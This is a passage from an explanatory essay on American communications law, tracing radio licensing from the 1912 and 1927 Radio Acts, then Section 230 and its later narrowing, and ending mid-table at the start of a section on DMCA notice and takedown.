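The Radio Act of 1912 dealt with ships and telegraphy. It made transmitting without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce a crime, but the attorney general advised that year that the Secretary had to license any citizen who applied. Licences were free and gave nobody the sole use of a frequency. This caused few problems while operators mostly sent messages from one point to another.

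On 2 November 1920 Westinghouse's station KDKA in Pittsburgh broadcast the presidential election results, partly to give people a reason to buy radio sets. The country had about 30 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later, according to *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990). The Department of Commerce had set aside only two frequencies for broadcasting, one of them for weather and crop reports, so stations in the same city had to take turns.

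Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, wanted the industry to govern itself as far as possible. He called four national radio conferences between 1922 and 1925, and large companies such as AT&T, General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) came to dominate them. In September 1922 Hoover opened a third frequency for Class B stations. They had to transmit at 500 to 1,000 watts and could not play phonograph records, so in practice they needed an expensive transmitter and live performers. About 30 stations qualified, and more than 500 stayed on the two old frequencies.

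In May 1923, after the second conference, Hoover opened a band of channels. He reserved 40 for Class B stations, spread over five zones of the country, and gave 36 to weaker stations. Many educational and religious stations ended up sharing time on the less desirable frequencies.

By late 1925 the band was full. The fourth conference resolved that nobody should get a new licence until the number of stations fell, and Hoover stopped issuing them. After that, anyone who wanted a station had to buy an existing one. The department allowed this and gave the licence to whoever bought the equipment. Its solicitor, Stephen Davis, told senators in 1926 that the department saw the buyer "as stepping into the shoes of the licensee".

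The Chicago Tribune bought a local station for $50,000 in 1924. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence, the Department of Commerce replied in January 1926 that every frequency was taken. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that buying a station would cost the unions $250,000. That September RCA paid AT&T $1 million for WEAF in New York, of which $200,000 was for the buildings and equipment and the rest was for the frequency.

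### The Zenith ruling

Hoover had no clear legal power to do most of this. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled against him for refusing a licence to Intercity, a telegraph company, though it let him choose the frequency that would cause the least interference. Broadcasters put up with his decisions for the next three years.

In 1926 the Zenith company's Chicago station, WJAZ, refused to share a frequency with a Denver station and moved to a different frequency without permission. Hoover sued and lost. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* explains, the court held that he could not add conditions to a licence beyond the general ones in the 1912 Act. On 8 July the acting attorney general, William Donovan, reached the same conclusion.

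Hoover did not appeal, although the Intercity ruling gave him some grounds to. He began licensing everyone who applied and did not try to arrange a truce, though broadcasters asked for one. Hazlett suspects that he was happy to let the confusion push Congress into acting, as Hoover had been asking for a radio law since 1922 and had said he would welcome a test case.

Lawyers called the next seven months "the breakdown of the law". One magazine estimated that by December about 75 new stations had started and as many old ones had changed frequency. Others raised their power or extended their hours. Foust puts the total at nearly 700 stations by 1927, up from about 500 under Hoover's controls.

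### Oak Leaves and the rights of the first user

An Illinois court soon protected listeners without relying on a federal licence. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, broadcast at 990 kHz, and the paper printed the station's programmes every day. In September 1926 another Chicago station moved to a nearby frequency, and the Tribune sued. The defendants in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* replied that a gap of 40 kHz was enough and that poor receivers caused any remaining noise.

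Judge Francis Wilson issued an injunction in October and refused to lift it in November. No earlier case dealt with radio frequencies, so he reasoned from the law on trade names, which lets a business stop a competitor from using a name it has made familiar to the public. WGN had spent money and time teaching people where to find it on the dial. Wilson held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered the newer station to stay at least 50 kHz away until a final hearing. The federal regulator chose the same gap for large cities the following year.

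If other courts had followed Wilson, the first station to use a frequency in an area would have come close to owning it. But *Oak Leaves* was one trial judge's temporary order, and scholars disagree about how much it influenced Congress. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, report the economist Charlotte Twight's objection that Congress had begun moving towards a law months earlier. The historian Hugh Aitken concedes that a single state ruling can explain only so much, but points out that people in the industry discussed it widely.

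Concern that stations would claim to own their frequencies came before Wilson's ruling. In January 1926, Senator Robert Howell proposed a bill requiring stations to disclaim any such right, because he wanted Congress to deal with those claims while radio was young. In December 1926, about a month after the ruling, both houses passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to sign away any claim to own a frequency.

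### What the 1927 Act said

President Calvin Coolidge signed the *Radio Act of 1927* on 23 February 1927. It provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof". To get a licence, applicants first had to sign a waiver of any claim based on having used the frequency before, so the Act directly rejected the principle of *Oak Leaves*.

A new body, the Federal Radio Commission, would grant licences where they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that Congress borrowed from public utility law and did not define. A broadcasting licence lasted at most three years, but the commission could renew it any number of times and had to offer a hearing before it turned an applicant down. Owners could sell a station only with written consent. The Act barred foreigners, and anyone a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio, from holding licences.

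The commission had five members, one from each of five zones. Congress meant it to hand most of its work to the Secretary of Commerce after a year, but kept extending its authority until 1934, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over.

### The first decisions

The commission began by ordering stations back to the frequencies that Hoover's department had given them. In April 1927 it declined to widen the broadcasting band beyond 550 to 1,500 kHz, arguing that listeners would need new sets to hear the extra stations. Hazlett finds this unconvincing, because nobody would have had to buy a new set. European countries gave broadcasting more spectrum, though they had far fewer stations. With the band fixed, the only ways to reduce interference were to remove stations or restrict them.

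The commissioners told their staff to rank stations by power, priority, past conduct and programme quality, and to put the least valuable ones on frequencies where they could do little harm. In July 1927 the commission failed to renew 83 licences. It wrote in its annual report for 1929 that between two stations with otherwise equal claims, the one with "the longest record of continuous service has the superior right". It denied that this amounted to ownership, and a much better newcomer could in theory displace an older station. But the commission was still applying a weaker form of Judge Wilson's rule, at its own discretion.

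Senators and representatives from the South and West complained that the East and Midwest were getting the best places in the broadcast band. In 1928 Congress passed the Davis Amendment, which required equal shares for the five zones. The commission then had to reassign frequencies across the whole band, and tried to disturb existing stations as little as possible.

### General Order 40

The new plan, General Order 40, came out on 30 August 1928 and took effect that November. There were 96 channels, spaced 10 kHz apart from 550 to 1,500 kHz. Foust describes how the plan divided them.

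| Type of channel | Number | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | One station at night across the whole country, eight channels to each zone |
| Regional | 35 | Two or three stations in each zone |
| Local | 15 | Low-power stations |
| Canadian | 6 | Canadian stations only |

Hundreds of stations therefore had to fit onto the 50 regional and local channels. The order, printed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin* (1928), lists the clear channels by zone. The first zone, which ran from Maine to Maryland, got 660, 710, 760, 860, 990, 1,060, 1,100 and 1,150 kHz, all at least 40 kHz apart. The fifth zone, which covered the mountain and Pacific states, Hawaii and Alaska, also got eight channels. Giving each zone an equal share left the West with far fewer stations for its area.

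Much of the plan dated from five years earlier, when Hoover had also reserved 40 channels for powerful stations and spread them over five zones, with the same 10 kHz spacing. The commission's engineers had discussed having from 25 to 50 clear channels, so physics did not dictate the number. J. D. Dellinger, the chief engineer, called the arrangement "fortuitous rather than logical or planned" and thought the commission could have done much better by starting over.

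The clear channels were supposed to serve remote rural listeners, but the commission gave them to stations that already had strong transmitters, most of which were in large cities. Its provisional plan of November 1927 gave New York and Chicago four clear channels each. Carl Butman, the commission's secretary, compared the big stations to fast trains, which get the right of way because they keep to their schedules. The acting chairman, Ira Robinson, objected to relying on "big business minded" engineers. In the 1930s the FCC estimated that more than half the country's land, home to over 21 million people, still had no reliable station at night.

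The commission also had trouble changing the plan afterwards. In 1928 it cut the evening hours of WGY, General Electric's station in Schenectady, and the company appealed. In 1929 a court rejected the claim that a licence was property, but restored the hours because WGY's service was in the public interest. In 1930 the commission tried to shift 15 clear channels to cure interference in the East, but three stations obtained a restraining order and the commission eventually gave up. An incumbent could keep its place by showing that listeners would miss it, even though it had no property right in its licence.

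### Networks and colleges

Advertising brought in little money when broadcasting began. Hoover said in 1922 that it was inconceivable to let radio drown in "advertising chatter". That same year AT&T began selling time on WEAF, and by the end of 1925 it had a network of 26 stations and charged $2,600 an hour for 13 of them. RCA bought the business in 1926 and built the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) around it. The Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927. The commission approved of advertising because it paid for programmes.

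Sources differ on how many clear channels went to the networks. One count gives network affiliates 21 of 24 clear-channel stations, but it is presumably early or partial, because the commission had reserved 40 channels. In another count, reprinted by Common Dreams (2008), networks owned or were affiliated with all but three of the 40. Foust writes that the independent stations quickly joined a network and that by the early 1930s all clear-channel stations were owned by or affiliated with one. The magazine Radio Broadcast (1928) noted with approval that three of New York State's four clear channels had gone to the main stations of three networks.

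The commission tried once to limit the networks' hold on these channels. In September 1928 it ordered clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other not to carry the same programme for more than an hour each evening. It postponed the rule five times and repealed it in December 1929 without ever enforcing it. One commissioner told Congress that listeners had protested because they wanted the New York programmes. By the end of 1938, according to the Federal Judicial Center, 341 of the 660 commercial stations had joined a national network, and network stations used 97 percent of the country's night-time broadcasting power.

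The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927, about 13 percent of all stations, to 43 in 1933, about 7 percent, according to a standard history of broadcasting cited by Hazlett. The commission gave nearly all of them part-time hours, which made it harder for colleges to attract listeners or justify the cost. *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*, a review of the historian Robert McChesney's work, describes how the commission favoured stations with general programmes over those that spoke for a cause, which it called propaganda stations.

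The commission was not the only reason that college stations closed. The Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities by the end of 1924, and many of these had probably closed or sold their stations before the commission existed. The Depression would have closed others in any case. The commission's own clearest harm was the part-time hours, and closures rose sharply in 1928 and 1929.

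### Why Congress chose licensing

One of four competing explanations for the licensing system came from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1959 that it rested on a mistake. Lawmakers thought that only the government could prevent interference, because frequencies were scarce. Coase pointed out that nearly everything in an economy is scarce. Nobody can use one field to grow wheat and park cars at the same time, and people avoid that conflict by owning land and selling it. He argued that the government could have defined rights to frequencies, auctioned them and let courts handle violations.

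Hazlett agrees with Coase about the remedy but not about the history. In Hazlett's account, lawmakers understood that frequencies could be privately owned, but rejected ownership because licensing benefited both them and established broadcasters more. The broadcasters got free frequencies and protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. This resembles regulatory capture, except that the regulators also gained. In 1925, the broadcasters' trade association had proposed a similar arrangement, in which licences would depend on public need, with "due consideration" for existing stations.

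The historian McChesney (1995), in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy*, concentrates on the years after 1927. In the early 1930s, an organised movement argued that commercial broadcasting was bad for democracy and wanted nonprofit stations to have the leading role. According to Foust's summary, McChesney argues that the movement was defeated because the industry and its allies in Washington kept postponing or defusing public debate about alternatives.

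Moss and Fein argue from lawmakers' own statements that Congress feared a few owners would control what Americans heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, competitors could start new ones, but if it bought the main radio stations, the public would be helpless. Senator James Couzens worried that one company could buy all the stations in Chicago. On this view, a market in frequencies was unacceptable even if it was efficient, for the same reason as a market in votes.

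The debates of 1926 and 1927 contradict most of Coase's history, because Congress considered private ownership of frequencies and tried to prevent it. Senator Howell's bill, the December resolution and the waiver in the Act were all directed against it. Representative Wallace White, who wrote the House bill, explained that without a law the courts would eventually have given priority to the first user. Coase's economic argument does not depend on this history and could still be right.

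Choosing between Hazlett's account and Moss and Fein's is harder. Some provisions did not benefit the established broadcasters. The ban on foreign owners reduced the number of people who could buy their stations, and the clause on monopolies threatened RCA, which in 1931 dropped some of its controls over competitors, apparently for fear of losing NBC's licences. These provisions are consistent with a real fear of concentration. The refusal to widen the band fits Hazlett's account better, because more channels would have meant more owners. But the commission made that decision, and Congress may have had different motives.

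*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 2014) extends the 1990 article's argument to 1934 and offers a further test of it. Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 law in the Communications Act of 1934, after seven years in which it could see whom the commission favoured. If the result had betrayed its intentions, Congress could have objected then. The re-enactment is good evidence that Congress had come to accept the result, but weaker evidence of what it had wanted in 1927, because by 1934 the networks were much stronger and had just beaten the reformers. McChesney's account would predict the same vote.

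Moss and Fein admit that the commission's preference for networks fits several theories, including their own, since regulators may have thought bland commercial stations unlikely to abuse their position. The fear of concentration also had some effect later, when the FCC limited networks' control over their affiliates in 1941. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Fear of concentrated power seems to explain why Congress refused to let anyone own a frequency, while the bargain Hazlett describes better explains the narrow band and the treatment of latecomers. Workload alone could explain some of the outcome, since five commissioners had nearly 700 stations to sort out and could save a great deal of work by starting from Hoover's list.

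### What lasted

In the terms set out earlier, the 1927 Act and the commission *kept* the powerful stations in their places, along with Hoover's system of classes and the sale of airtime to advertisers. They *altered* the trade in stations by requiring official consent for sales. They *replaced* the practice of granting licences on request, and ended the move towards letting stations own a frequency by using it first.

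The powerful stations would probably have kept their places without the Radio Act of 1927. If other courts had followed *Oak Leaves*, WGN and stations like it would have had stronger rights than the commission gave them. Networks and paid advertising were already spreading before 1927. The Act made more difference to weak stations and newcomers. Under a rule of first use, a college that had been on the air since 1922 might have had a frequency to keep or sell, but the commission could cut its hours without compensation. Because the band stayed narrow, few frequencies were open to newcomers.

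Later changes mostly left existing stations alone. Congress repealed the equal shares for zones in 1936, but Foust, writing in 2000, found the clear-channel plan of the late 1920s still largely intact. Licence renewal became the norm. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* traces how the government chose between rival applicants for new licences, using public interest hearings from 1927 until 1981 and then lotteries for some services. In 1993 Congress let the FCC hold auctions, though not for radio and television stations. It extended auctions to new commercial stations in 1997, but existing broadcasters did not have to bid for the frequencies they were using.

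## Section 230 and the freedom of US platforms to moderate as they choose

Congress began licensing broadcasters partly because there were more stations than frequencies. Online services have no such limit, and in 1997 the Supreme Court gave that as one reason not to treat the internet like radio. But nobody knew at first whether online services were liable for messages their customers wrote. Congress settled this in 1996 with Section 230, a liability shield that protected what the services were already doing and attached very few conditions.

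### How the early services kept order

Lawyers use the word "intermediary" for a service that carries or hosts what other people publish. In the early 1990s the big American intermediaries were CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL), which sold subscribers dial-up access to news, chat rooms and bulletin boards.

CompuServe had more than 150 forums and mostly left other people to run them. An outside company, Cameron Communications, ran the one for journalists under a contract that let it edit and delete material, following standards that CompuServe set.

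From 1990, Prodigy advertised its control over content, presenting itself as a family-oriented network and comparing itself to a newspaper, according to the court opinion reprinted by Issues in Internet Law. It issued content guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive words and contracted with "Board Leaders" to enforce the guidelines. Prodigy said it changed these methods some time after 1993, according to a case summary by the lawyer Samson. By the middle of the decade, its subscribers were posting about 60,000 messages a day, too many for anyone to read before they appeared.

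AOL's terms of service let it remove messages and close accounts, and unpaid volunteers patrolled many of its chat rooms. All three companies could remove posts at will, and no statute specified when they had to.

### Why the moderated service lost in court

American libel law treats a newspaper as a publisher, so it can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints as if it had written the letter itself. A bookshop is a distributor, and is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. The distinction has some constitutional backing. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require the city to prove that he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that under such a law, shops would sell only what their owners had read.

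In 1990 *Rumorville*, a newsletter carried in CompuServe's journalism forum, made disparaging claims about a competitor. The competitor's owners sued, and in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) a federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe. The judge found that it had no more control over the newsletter than "a public library, book store, or newsstand" would, as quoted by the Digital Media Law Project. The test was whether CompuServe "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, according to the opinion as reprinted by Phrack, an online magazine for hackers. The owners had no evidence that it did.

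In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had content guidelines and used software and people to enforce them, even though they did not catch everything. Prodigy and CompuServe differed less than the opposite rulings in their cases suggest, since CompuServe's contractor could also delete posts, but Prodigy had told the public that it exercised control.

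The two rulings together gave services a reason not to moderate. A company that ignored its boards would be liable only for what it knew about, while one that tried to remove abuse risked liability for everything it missed.

Stratton Oakmont soon dropped the suit and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling, as RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports. Ain refused to withdraw the ruling. The brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous user may well have been right.

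### What Congress wrote

Ain's ruling bound no other court, but Congress reacted to it, much as it had reacted in 1926 to the *Oak Leaves* decision on radio frequencies. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, offered an amendment that the House approved by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, ten weeks after the ruling. The Senate preferred to make it a crime to show indecent material to children online. Congress combined the two approaches in the Communications Decency Act, which became law in February 1996. The report accompanying the final text named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision that Section 230 would overrule.

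Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating a service or a user "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another", and mainly covers what a service leaves up. Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects companies that supply filtering tools. Only the protection for restricting material mentions good faith, and neither provision requires a service to remove anything.

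The shield never covered federal crimes or intellectual property. It does block state-law claims that are inconsistent with it, which include most libel suits.

In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the Act's main indecency rules because they would have suppressed a great deal of lawful speech between adults. Section 230, which Congress had passed alongside those rules, was not at issue and remained in force. It would probably have passed by itself, given the House vote.

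### Zeran and the meaning of "publisher"

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement on AOL for "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with slogans mocking the attack. It told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle businessman who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received many abusive calls and, according to the Internet Law Treatise's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, complained to AOL repeatedly over four days. AOL removed the first message, but others appeared. Zeran sued, alleging that AOL had taken too long to remove the posts.

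Zeran's lawyers argued that Section 230 only prevented courts from treating AOL as a publisher, and that AOL could still be liable as a distributor because Zeran had told it about the messages. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in November 1997. RCFP's *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997) calls the ruling the first attempt by a federal appeals court to interpret the section.

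The court reasoned that a distributor who knowingly keeps spreading a libel is liable because the law then regards the distributor as a kind of publisher, so a ban on treating AOL as a publisher also ruled out distributor liability. It also reasoned that if services could be sued over libels they knew about, each complaint would force a service to investigate quickly and make a legal judgment, and deleting the post would be the safe choice. Anyone who disliked a message could get it removed by complaining. A service that looked for abuse would also keep learning about libels it could then be sued over, which would again discourage moderation.

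The opposing argument is that Congress chose the word "publisher" just after a case that had depended on the difference between publishers and distributors. Congress set out to overrule *Stratton Oakmont* and did not mention *Cubby*, under which CompuServe could have been liable if it had known about the defamatory statements. Justice Clarence Thomas made a version of this argument in 2020, adding that another part of the same Act punished companies for knowingly displaying indecent material to children. Thomas thought it would be odd for Congress to create liability based on knowledge in one section and abolish it in another without saying so.

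The table shows how much depends on the choice.

| Legal rule | Service moderates, nobody has complained | Service knows of a libel and leaves it up |
|---|---|---|
| *Stratton Oakmont* | May be liable | May be liable |
| Section 230, as Zeran read it | Not liable | May be liable |
| Section 230, as the court read it | Not liable | Not liable |

Zeran's reading fits the history at least as well as the court's, because it would have solved Prodigy's problem. The court's warning about deletion was a good prediction, but Congress could have accepted that result. Other federal appeals courts nevertheless followed the decision, and Cox and Wyden have both supported a broad reading of their law.

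### The practice that the law kept

In the terms set out earlier, Section 230 *kept* the early practice of letting each service write its own rules and enforce them as it saw fit. It *replaced* the common-law duty that was beginning to reach online services, which required a company to act on a libel it knew about or risk a lawsuit.

Without Section 230, services would probably still have written their own rules, since Prodigy had already done so to attract families. It seems much less likely that they could have kept ignoring complaints. Where Section 230 does not apply, as with copyright in the United States and illegal content in Europe, a service's protection from liability depends on acting after a complaint.

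Platforms used this freedom to build a large private system of moderation. *The New Governors* (2018), by the legal scholar Kate Klonick, describes this system using, in part, interviews with people who wrote the early rules at YouTube and Facebook. Facebook's first moderators had about a page of instructions and a general direction to remove whatever felt wrong. That stopped working as the site spread to other countries and hired more reviewers, who disagreed about what was wrong. The staff replaced the instructions with detailed rules that thousands of contractors could apply consistently, and specialists handled the difficult cases. Klonick compares the result to a legal system that has written rules, trained judges and revisions when a decision goes badly, but gives the public little say. The companies had no legal obligation to do this. Their reasons included their founders' belief in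 free speech and the need to keep users from leaving.

When Congress passed Section 230, it was protecting services on the scale of Prodigy. In 2024 the Supreme Court noted that Facebook users share more than 100 billion messages a day, well over a million times as many as Prodigy carried.

### FOSTA and its effects

Congress first narrowed Section 230's protection substantially in 2018, with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that Section 230 barred a suit by three women who said that traffickers had sold them as minors through Backpage, a classified advertising site. They alleged that Backpage had designed its rules to help the traffickers. FOSTA let victims sue and states prosecute websites in some sex-trafficking cases. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote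 or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA, saying it could not take the risk. But the FBI seized Backpage under older laws five days before the president signed the bill, so the new law did not close the site it was aimed at.

In a 2021 review, GAO found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, against the operator of a site called CityXGuide. Prosecutors told GAO they already had other charges that worked, such as money laundering. GAO also found that the market had scattered across many sites, some based abroad, which made it harder for the FBI to find victims and gather evidence. The loss of Backpage probably caused much of that, and its effect is hard to separate from FOSTA's. In a 2020 survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, most respondents reported less stable incomes after FOSTA, and about a third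 reported more violence from clients. The group opposed the law and surveyed fewer than a hundred people online, so the figures may not describe sex workers in general.

Courts then read the exception narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, ruled that victims could sue Reddit only if Reddit's own conduct amounted to trafficking. FOSTA has therefore produced few court victories, but it led a lawful service to delete a whole category of posts, much as the judges in *Zeran* had predicted.

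### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 created the duty that Zeran had wanted, but only for intimate images published without consent. It made publishing such images a crime, including fakes made with AI, and gave platforms that mainly host users' posts until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to report them. Once it receives a valid request, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A request needs a signature, enough information to find the image and a statement that the victim did not consent.

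The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and victims cannot sue a platform under it. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is also protected from lawsuits over the removal. Critics point out that the Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right to object, which encourages platforms to delete images before checking the requests. The Act does not amend Section 230, but it changed moderation practice by setting a removal deadline for one category of content. Services still decide for themselves how to answer complaints about libel or harassment.

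### Recommendations and addictive design

Prodigy showed messages more or less in the order they arrived, but modern platforms choose which posts each person sees. Courts disagree about whether making that choice still counts as publishing someone else's words. In 2019 the appeals court in New York ruled that it did, in a suit alleging that Facebook's algorithms had connected terrorists. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2023 in a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, but decided the case on other grounds.

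In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted moderation, a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression. Weeks later the appeals court in Philadelphia drew on that ruling in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The judges reasoned that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, they were not information from someone else, so Section 230 did not protect them.

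Other plaintiffs have sued over the design of platforms instead of their content. Nevada is suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over endless scrolling, automatic video play, notifications and posts that vanish after a day, which the state says are meant to keep teenagers online. Nevada's supreme court let the suit go ahead because it found these features neutral as to content. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, Meta compares its choices to a newspaper's decisions about what goes on the front page. Prodigy lost its case in 1995 because of the same comparison. Meta also counts eight courts that agree with its reading of Section 230 and four that do not. The highest court in Massachusetts sided with the plaintiffs in April 2026 because the alleged harm came from the design and not from the posts, according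 to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

Design is hard to separate from content. Endless scrolling would addict nobody if the page were blank, which supports Meta. But a court could order a stopping point after 50 videos without objecting to any particular video, whereas the libel suits Congress had in mind in 1996 objected to particular statements.

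On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened Section 230's protection in a more procedural way. Meta and TikTok had appealed after a trial judge refused to dismiss thousands of addiction suits. According to MLex, the court rejected the appeals because Section 230 is a "defense to liability—not immunity from suit". A company must therefore go through the whole case before an appeals court will consider whether the section protects it. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, argues that early dismissal was the law's main benefit, because a small website will delete a post to avoid paying for a trial it would win. It cites the section's historian, Jeff Kosseff, who says the judges misread its history. Congress added the words "No cause of action may be brought" late in the process, and Kosseff says it did so to stop lawsuits as well as damages.

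Sixteen days later Meta settled with 47 states. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026) and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for minors. The Ninth Circuit's ruling was at most part of the reason, because a trial was already under way and some of the claims concerned children's data and did not depend on Section 230. Even so, the settlement will change Meta's practices more than any amendment to Section 230 has.

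### The bills to end the shield

In December 2025 the senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act with eight colleagues. It would repeal the section two years after becoming law. One sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, described the bill as a way to make technology companies negotiate, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Durbin's office. By mid-2026 Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* listed no action on the bill after its referral to a committee. A House bill would end the section's legal protection sooner, after 31 December 2026, but LegisLetter's *H.R. 6746* (2026) showed no cosponsors in April. Both bills lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

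The narrower Algorithm Accountability Act would remove a platform's protection if it failed to meet a duty of care, according to Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety*. At the same Senate hearing, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute suggested protecting only companies that met new rules on privacy, transparency and compatibility with other services. Either plan would make Section 230 a safe harbour, which protects platforms only if they meet set conditions.

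### Why the shield has lasted

The Constitution accounts for part of this freedom. After *Moody*, a platform could probably remove most lawful posts even if Congress repealed Section 230, because choosing what to carry is a form of speech. But the Constitution does not seem to require the result in *Zeran*, which protects platforms even after they receive a complaint. The 1959 bookseller case protects people who do not know what they are distributing, and a website owner who has read a complaint does know. Without Section 230, platforms that ignored complaints would therefore have little constitutional protection.

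Reliance on Section 230 explains more of why it has lasted. American services that host comments, reviews or videos have grown up without having to treat each complaint as a potential lawsuit, and Craigslist's reaction to FOSTA shows how quickly a company may drop a service when that changes. Small hosts have the most to lose. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that hosts without Meta's money will respond to the new ruling by deleting their users' posts.

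Lobbying also matters, though it is hard to measure. Blumenthal accuses Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and others of supporting reform in public while their lobbyists fight it. FOSTA moved forward after the main internet trade association dropped its opposition in late 2017, and Meta supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Neither law passed over determined resistance from the largest companies, though two laws are a small sample. Fight for the Future, another digital-rights group, also defends the section. Its campaign page, *Bad Internet Bills*, counts more than 540,000 actions by its supporters against a set of bills that includes the repeal.

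The sponsors of repeal also want different things from it. In the announcement of the Senate bill, Durbin wants companies to do more about the abuse of children, which would mean taking down more content, while Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wants them to stop suppressing conservative views, which would mean taking down less. That disagreement may protect Section 230, because it is much easier to find a majority against the section than a majority for a replacement. Even Matthew Bergman, whose law firm has led the addiction suits, told senators in 2026 that he opposed full repeal, according to techyes' *Section 230 reform hearing jawboning social media* (2026). He would prefer Congress to clarify that the section does not cover the way a platform is designed.

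## Notice and takedown, from copyright law to automated filters

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so Congress dealt with it in a separate law in 1998. That law created a safe harbour that protects a host from damages if it removes material when the copyright owner complains. The largest platforms later went well beyond that rule, and European law has since made several of their extra measures compulsory.

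### Copyright complaints before 1998

Netcom, one of the largest American internet access providers, enforced its own terms of service, as AOL did. By 1995 it had suspended subscribers more than a thousand times, for offences such as advertising, obscenity and posting off topic. Its terms prohibited copyright infringement, and it had acted against people who posted commercial software.

Copyright owners who complained about ordinary writing could expect less help. In December 1994 two publishers of Scientology's texts asked Netcom to cut off Dennis Erlich, a former minister who was posting long extracts from L. Ron Hubbard's works to a discussion group. Erlich reached the internet through a bulletin board with about 500 paying users, which Thomas Klemesrud ran from home over a Netcom connection. Klemesrud asked the publishers to prove that they owned the copyrights, and they refused. Netcom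 said it could not shut out Erlich without shutting out all of Klemesrud's users, and it did not look at the posts. The publishers sued Erlich, Klemesrud and Netcom.

Providers had little idea of their legal risk. A person can infringe copyright without intending to, and in 1993 a federal court in Florida had held the operator of a small bulletin board liable for *Playboy* pictures that a subscriber had uploaded. In the Scientology case, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (1995), Judge Ronald Whyte compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine that the public uses. Its computers copied every message automatically, so Netcom did not itself infringe. But it could be liable for contributing to Erlich's infringement if it knew that a post was infringing and failed to take simple measures available to stop it.

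Whyte also wrote that a provider would not be liable for leaving a post up if it could not reasonably verify the claim, perhaps because the post might be fair use or the owner had supplied no documents. Digital Law Online, a legal treatise, says that Congress later codified rulings like this one, which is broadly right, although Congress did not keep this allowance for doubt in the same form.

### The bargain in Section 512

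Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which became law in October 1998, covers four activities of online service providers. A paper published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists them as carrying data, caching it, storing what users upload, and linking. A provider that meets the section's conditions does not owe damages for its users' infringements. If it doesn't meet them, the copyright owner still has to prove the provider liable under ordinary copyright law.

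Every provider needs a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. A host must also name an agent to receive complaints and remove material promptly after a proper notice. It loses protection if it already knew about the infringement and left the material up, or if it profits directly from infringement that it can control. It has no duty to search for copies, so copyright owners find them and ask hosts to remove them, usually without going to court. The legal scholar Schultz told the Senate that Congress expected the two sides to cooperate this way until the owner could sue the person who had posted the file.

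The table follows one notice, adapting an example from Saylor Academy in which Alice posts a song and Bob says he owns it. The dates are invented.

| Date | What happens | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
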